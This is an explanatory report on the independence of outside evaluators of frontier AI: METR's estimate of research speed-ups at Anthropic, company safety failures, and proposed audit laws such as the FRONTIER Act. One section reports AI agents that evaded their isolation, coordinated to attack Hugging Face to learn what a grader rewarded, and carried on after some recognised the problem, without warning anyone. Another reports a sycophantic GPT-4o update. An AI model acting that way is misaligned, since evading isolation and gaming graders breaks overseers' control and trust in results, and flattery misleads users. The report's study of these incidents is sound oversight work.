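METR published its own estimate alongside the November review. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence comes mainly from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny reports the main result and what happened when METR changed its assumptions.

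| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa notes that METR found most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the overall uncertainty. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later progress look faster.

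METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The benchmarks may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the improvement in later ones. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Cotra, who did not work on this project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion doesn't follow directly from METR's estimate, although it is a natural reading. The threshold concerns overall capabilities, while METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and METR's baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was unusually fast for part of that period, the ratio Anthropic has to use would be below 1.9.

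METR had good access to records but did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so the results may not apply to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but it was less sure how much AI contributed. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on that either.

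In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This could easily be an exaggeration, like the programmers' answers in 2025, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Although the number is much higher, it does not contradict a doubling in the company's overall progress, because it measures how fast employees do their own work.

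Cotra explains that a model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the researchers' methods use that power. If each has contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so working faster only partly speeds up the discovery of better methods. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra allows for methods needing to improve two to three times as fast, which means labour has to be four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast.

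That is close to the employees' answer, but the calculation assumes a simple formula and starts from METR's uncertain estimate. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the required speed-up in labour would be far smaller.

### When outsiders expected less than the company

Several outsiders had expected less acceleration than Anthropic reported, so outsiders are not always more alarmed than the lab. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

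Redwood Research had also doubted an earlier claim that Anthropic's Mythos model made the company's staff four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if its staff had no AI help but worked four times as fast. The post called a speed-up of that size very unlikely. METR's later estimate suggests that Anthropic may have reached that speed-up by October, but staff were using newer models by then, so Redwood could still have been right about Mythos.

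A company has mixed motives for reporting faster research, which can impress investors but also trigger obligations under a safety policy. Anthropic's estimates are higher than Redwood's, but that doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic was frank or that Redwood was lenient. METR's November finding is somewhat more credible because it contradicted what METR's team had expected.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

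In late August, OpenAI and outside investigators published separate accounts of the July 2026 attack. The outside account mainly added an explanation of how the agents reasoned and cooperated. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to coordinate and pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

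The investigators had data on 1,206 agents, and roughly 700 of the transcripts showed signs that the agent had taken part in the attack. Redwood Research and METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers. Locking away the answers would not stop an agent that is mainly trying to learn what the grader rewards.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, reports that in at least twenty transcripts the agent considered whether to join the attack or cheat in some other way. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried to. This suggests that some agents recognised the problem and carried on, which is more worrying than if none had noticed.

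In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz found METR and Redwood's report far more revealing than OpenAI's technical report, which disappointed him. He thought OpenAI's report contained one important new fact and some sensible plans for better security, but mostly confirmed what people already knew and included little about the company's decisions or safety culture.

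The outside evaluators' agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, so they could not fill all of those gaps or contradict the company on the matters that reflected worst on its managers. The two reports mostly covered different questions, so the lack of open disagreement between them is weak evidence that OpenAI's account was complete.

### Problems that company staff noticed first

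Staff at OpenAI had warned executives about poor security months before that attack. Some of the company's expert testers also said that GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off before OpenAI launched an update to the model in April 2025. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, after users complained. OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and admitted that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

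An outside evaluator might have raised the same concern, but OpenAI could have ignored them as it ignored its own testers. The company had no rule that gave the testers' judgement enough weight against favourable numbers.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a different kind of failure. The company had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content, and retroactively changed its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In-house staff deserve credit for reporting the gap, but they took most of a year to notice it. An outsider would have struggled to establish how long the gap had lasted, because that requires internal records.

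Such disclosures make the number of published failures a misleading measure of a company's honesty, because a company that looks hard for problems and reports them will have a longer list than one that does neither. Anthropic appears in most of the cases above partly because it writes detailed risk reports and invites METR to criticise them. Developers that have done less of this may have had worse disagreements with outsiders in private, or may have avoided disagreements by not asking for outside review.

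Anthropic can usually choose which of its reports an outsider reviews. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, can also request an external review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* appeared.

### A comparison of hundreds of evaluations

Individual cases can't show whether outsiders generally find more than companies do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt so far to compare the two. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers that had tested both their own models and other companies'.

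The researchers scored how well each source covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They also interviewed model developers at companies and nonprofits.

Researchers found that developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and that their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could give authoritative information on things like the sources of their data, the cost of training and the labour involved. People interviewed for the research said companies gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped sell a product or a regulation required them.

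The way the researchers chose their sources probably makes third parties look more thorough. They searched for third-party papers on each of the seven subjects and generally kept only peer-reviewed ones, but they accepted model cards, blog posts and press releases from developers. A paper devoted to bias will cover bias in more depth than a general document about a new model. A comparison of the best in-house research with the best outside research might find a smaller difference.

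Reuel and colleagues also measured only what people reported. They did not check whether the reports were accurate, what testing went unpublished, or whether a developer and an outsider who tested the same model got different results.

The study excluded joint evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because they covered subjects outside its scope, such as biological weapons. Most of the third parties it included were researchers who chose their own questions and did not need a developer's invitation. The results therefore support the view that such researchers cover subjects companies neglect, but they can't show whether an evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI would be equally forthcoming.

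## What rules would protect an evaluator's independence?

METR and Apollo Research could examine unreleased models only because the companies agreed. Lawmakers, researchers and evaluators have proposed rules that would strengthen outside evaluators' position, but each rule relieves only some of the pressures on them. A ban on owning shares, for instance, would not help an evaluator who is afraid of losing access.

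### Shares, past jobs and future jobs

Evaluators have already written their own standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people should not work on an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company being evaluated. This is stricter than METR's general policy, which sometimes relies on disclosure instead. The forum's members can apply AEF-1 to their own staff, but it binds a developer only if the developer signs a contract that includes its terms.

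An equity ban removes the most obvious financial reason for an evaluator to go easy on a company. It doesn't cover shares in the company's competitors, which could make an evaluator too harsh, or investments in the evaluator itself, such as Anthropic's stake in Goodfire. Barnes's trouble with OpenAI shares suggests that a ban would work better if developers had to let departing staff sell their shares, since people need a way to comply.

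A public register of interests can cover more, including donors, contracts, past employers and current job negotiations. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory. A register may discourage evaluators from taking on conflicts that would look bad when published, though it doesn't remove existing ones. It has to cover the right details, unlike the METR checklist that missed Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI. Friendships are harder to list, and few people would want to publish theirs.

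Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit work. American accountants have a similar rule. If someone from the audit team takes a top finance job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. In AI, a compulsory wait would make a future job less tempting, but many people would wait a year for shares worth millions. The rule would also keep some of the best-informed people out of audit work. A two-year wait might have kept Cunningham from helping METR with the part of its *Frontier Risk Report* that covered OpenAI.

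### Selling other services

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American accountants from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because that income could be worth more than the audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar ban on evaluators selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

This would remove one reason to be lenient, but it might not apply to the best-known case, Accenture, whose main commercial interest in Anthropic comes from helping other businesses use Claude, not from advising Anthropic. A rule would have to cover joint ventures and resale partnerships as well. Even then, the evaluator would still earn a fee, which can be enough to make a small firm eager for repeat business.

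### Who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but don't settle on one. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more detailed plan, in which a law would make developers pay into a fund in advance. An administrator that neither developers nor evaluators help govern would choose the evaluator, assign the work and pay for it. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

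Compulsory payment by an industry has a precedent in American drug companies, which have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the board's fees pay for supervision, while listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

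A voluntary fund would be easier to set up, but companies could also more easily underfund it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. That money was meant to last six years, and the board depends on Meta to add more. An AI fund on those terms would protect an individual report fairly well, but everyone involved would know that future funding depended on the companies' approval.

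Evaluators paid from a compulsory fund would not need to please a client, but they might need to please the fund's administrator, who could prefer evaluators that finish on time and cause no trouble.

Even without a fund, a regulator can choose the evaluator instead of the company. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm, appoint an outside expert to do it and make the firm pay. An AI regulator with that power could stop a company from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. But it would still have to choose from a small number of evaluators, many of which have ties to the company.

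### Dismissal and lawsuits

An evaluator that might not be kept on has a reason to be selective about which disagreements it raises with the developer. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement. Charnock and colleagues say an agreement should cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection, and they warn that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence.

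A contract could also bar a company from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome finding, but this is hard to enforce because the company can usually find another reason. Meta's trust is a better model. It holds the Oversight Board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one early. A milder option is to require disclosure. Under American securities rules, a listed company that dismisses its auditor must say so publicly and report any recent disagreements over the accounts. A similar rule would let Anthropic end its arrangement with METR but require it to disclose the dismissal and any recent disagreements.

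None of this protects an evaluator whose contract expires, which is the more likely risk in a six-week pilot like Transluce's. Longer contracts would help more, though evaluators could become too familiar with the lab.

People who test public products without an invitation need protection from lawsuits and account bans. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that these risks have led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise or law that shields good-faith testing. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that many researchers don't report the flaws they discover or tell just one developer, even when the flaws also affect other companies' models. It proposes legal protection for researchers and a checklist for responsible reporting.

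Brundage and colleagues would limit a safe harbour to testers who follow established good practice, so a careless or malicious tester could still face a legal claim. That limit seems sensible. But a safe harbour only stops a company from punishing testers for what they find, and doesn't give them access to unreleased models.

### Accreditation and a supervisor for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities, so an organisation that is good at testing hacking abilities would not automatically qualify to judge a company's governance. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

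Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body re-examine a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that attract credible complaints. They also suggest adding test cases to evaluators' routine work without telling them, as some forensic laboratories do.

A supervisor gives an evaluator something to lose by being lenient. The supervisor could also read evidence that the public can't. For METR's November assessment of Anthropic, a supervisor could have checked whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions and whether the redactions were justified.

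But supervision hasn't made financial audits reliably good. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately choose riskier ones. Several PCAOB employees also leaked confidential plans for upcoming inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, where some of them had gone to work or hoped to. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct. An AI supervisor would recruit from an even smaller pool, so its staff would need equity bans and cooling-off periods too.

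### Why rewarding auditors for each catch can backfire

A government might try to make auditors tougher by paying them for each unsafe developer they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to show how this could fail. In the model, auditors decide how much effort to make, developers decide whether to behave safely, and both tend to copy whatever has worked well for others. Some developers learn to behave safely only when they face a careful auditor.

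That last assumption causes the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful audit costs $200,000 more than a careless one and the government pays auditors $1 million for each reckless developer they catch. Developers facing a careful auditor behave well, so the auditor catches nobody and ends up $200,000 worse off than a careless competitor. Careful auditing disappears, and developers become reckless again.

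Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors by default and withholding the money from any auditor who missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. If the payment is $500,000 and careful auditing costs an extra $200,000, a careful auditor keeps $300,000. A careless one keeps the full $500,000 unless the government discovers its mistake, so careful auditing pays better on average as long as the government discovers more than 40% of such mistakes.

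Someone therefore still has to check the auditors under this model. It assumes that a government can later find out what an auditor missed, which is plausible for a crude security hole but much less plausible for a hidden aim in an AI model. It also leaves out friendships, professional pride and the fear of losing access. Its result is still a useful warning against paying auditors for each flaw they find.

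### What the law required in late 2026

Lawmakers have adopted few of these protections. The main laws and proposals leave the developer to choose its own evaluator.

| Law, code or bill | Status | Must a developer use an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed it | Usually, for models that pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, but it must disclose how it uses them |
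| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Before a committee of the US House | Yes, if it becomes law |

The EU's code is voluntary, though signing it gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign agree to test their riskiest models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for an evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could also qualify for it by offering terms so unattractive that nobody suitable applies.

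The code gives some protection to outsiders who test models after release. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against testers who meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure policy.

SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. New York's law is similar. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies Illinois's requirement for independent audits as the main difference between that state's law and the other two.

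The Illinois law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), these developers will have to commission an independent audit of their compliance and publish a summary. Kalkar and colleagues add that the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but that the law doesn't name an authority to approve them.

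California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set out by 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", though no developer has to hire one. According to the law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees but may not accept any payment that depends on the result. They must stay free of the company's control and report changes in their funding each year. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

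Lawmakers dropped a more controversial part of SB 813. Under an earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified developer's model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. That would have made a certificate very valuable, and so increased developers' temptation to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

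### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as only introduced.

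The bill has two tiers. A developer with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer that had spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and cover models that only the company's staff use.

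Several clauses would protect evaluators. For the yearly audit, the auditor and developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The audit report would have to list conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. A verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording first. Developers would have to give verifiers timely access to staff and unredacted records, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

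The bill would also have changed the dispute over METR's November assessment if that had been a verifier's report. Anthropic could still have removed trade secrets from the public version, but it would have had to describe and justify the cuts. Federal officials could have read the full text and asked for a review of any redaction that seemed too broad.

Under the bill, the government could order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier result, similar to the repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment. But the developer would still pick its regular verifier, and the bill's section on verification doesn't stop it from switching after a harsh report. The Commerce Department could add a rule against switching, since the bill leaves the details of verifiers' conflicts of interest to the department's regulations.

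In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing, with fines tied to worldwide revenue that would rise for repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and for government power to stop dangerous training. Compulsory testing would make it much harder for a company to exclude outside evaluators altogether. But a company could still replace a critical evaluator with a gentler one unless the law also took away its choice of evaluator.

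Kalkar and colleagues worry that such proposals concentrate on catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would probably fall outside it. Outside evaluators could then examine a developer's disaster plans closely but give little scrutiny to the harms its customers encounter.

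### Should developers choose among private verifiers?

The FRONTIER Act draws on legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's older idea of "regulatory markets". Under her proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, supports a version he calls "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision.

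Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the labs do, and that detailed rules would soon be outdated. Private verifiers could hire specialists and change their methods without waiting for a new law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned Ball's idea into model legislation, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". According to an article in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier safety is now inside the labs, and a guaranteed market would give engineers and researchers somewhere else to use it.

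The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* accepts much of the case for private expertise but objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers that certify them. Verifiers would then compete partly by being easy to satisfy. The evidence from New York's garages suggests this is a serious risk even when the state licenses and inspects the testers.

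Under the bill, a verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. This would work well if failures came to light quickly, but catastrophes are rare. A lax verifier that leaves a 1% yearly chance of disaster has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99^10). The threat of losing a licence would be more convincing if the government often used its power to order repeat assessments.

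The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small organisations would assess a frontier lab, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But near-total immunity gives verifiers less reason to be careful. Unlike a safe harbour for researchers, it mainly protects the verifier from lawsuits by victims, not by the developer.

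The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would want an accurate assessment and could send in an evaluator of its choice. This deals with the conflict of interest more directly than a licence does.

Its weakness is that an insurer cares about the claims it might have to pay, which may be a small part of the harm. If a policy paid out at most $1 billion and an accident did $50 billion of damage, the insurer would bear only 2% of the loss. Insurers also may not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have asked regulators about excluding them from their policies.

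The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a law could keep competing private verifiers and let the government or an insurer decide which one examines each developer. Verifiers could still compete on the quality of their methods, and the supporters' arguments about speed and expertise would mostly still hold. But developers would lose the ability to reward a verifier for being agreeable.

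### Cost and missing standards

The fee itself for a mandatory audit is unlikely to be a serious burden for the companies these laws cover, though critics say audits would cost too much, particularly for smaller companies. METR's November assessment took roughly half of one person's working year. Even at $1 million per person per year, that work would cost about $500,000, or around 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered in Illinois. A full audit might need ten times as much work, which would cost about 1% of that revenue.

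The larger cost is probably the developer's own staff time and any delay to a launch. Illinois limits the delay by asking for a yearly audit instead of one before each release, but a risky model could then be on sale for months before an auditor looks at it.

The objection that audits would arrive before standards exist is harder to answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could easily disagree. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, noted that without agreed standards an audit may involve weighing many factors, so readers need to know its scope and methods. One commenter told the agency that auditors should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions, partly because they might be liable for false assurance.

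Some useful questions have yes-or-no answers. An auditor could look in Anthropic's records for a failure such as the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, even without a settled science of alignment. Audits could begin by checking whether companies keep their written promises, as in Illinois. But a company can make such an audit easier to pass by promising less, so regulators would need to set minimum content for the promises.

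Kalkar and colleagues would phase in further duties as researchers develop reliable methods. Complete standards could take a long time to develop, because nobody has much reason to write them until someone has to use them. The history of accounting offers some support for starting before standards are complete. American law began to require independent audits of listed companies in the 1930s, but the profession didn't adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s.

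In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with audited accounts, had invented about $19 million of its assets, including stock in warehouses its auditors had never visited. Early AI audits will probably also miss things that later look obvious. Kalkar and colleagues would at least require evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for a question, so that readers don't mistake an untested risk for a small one.
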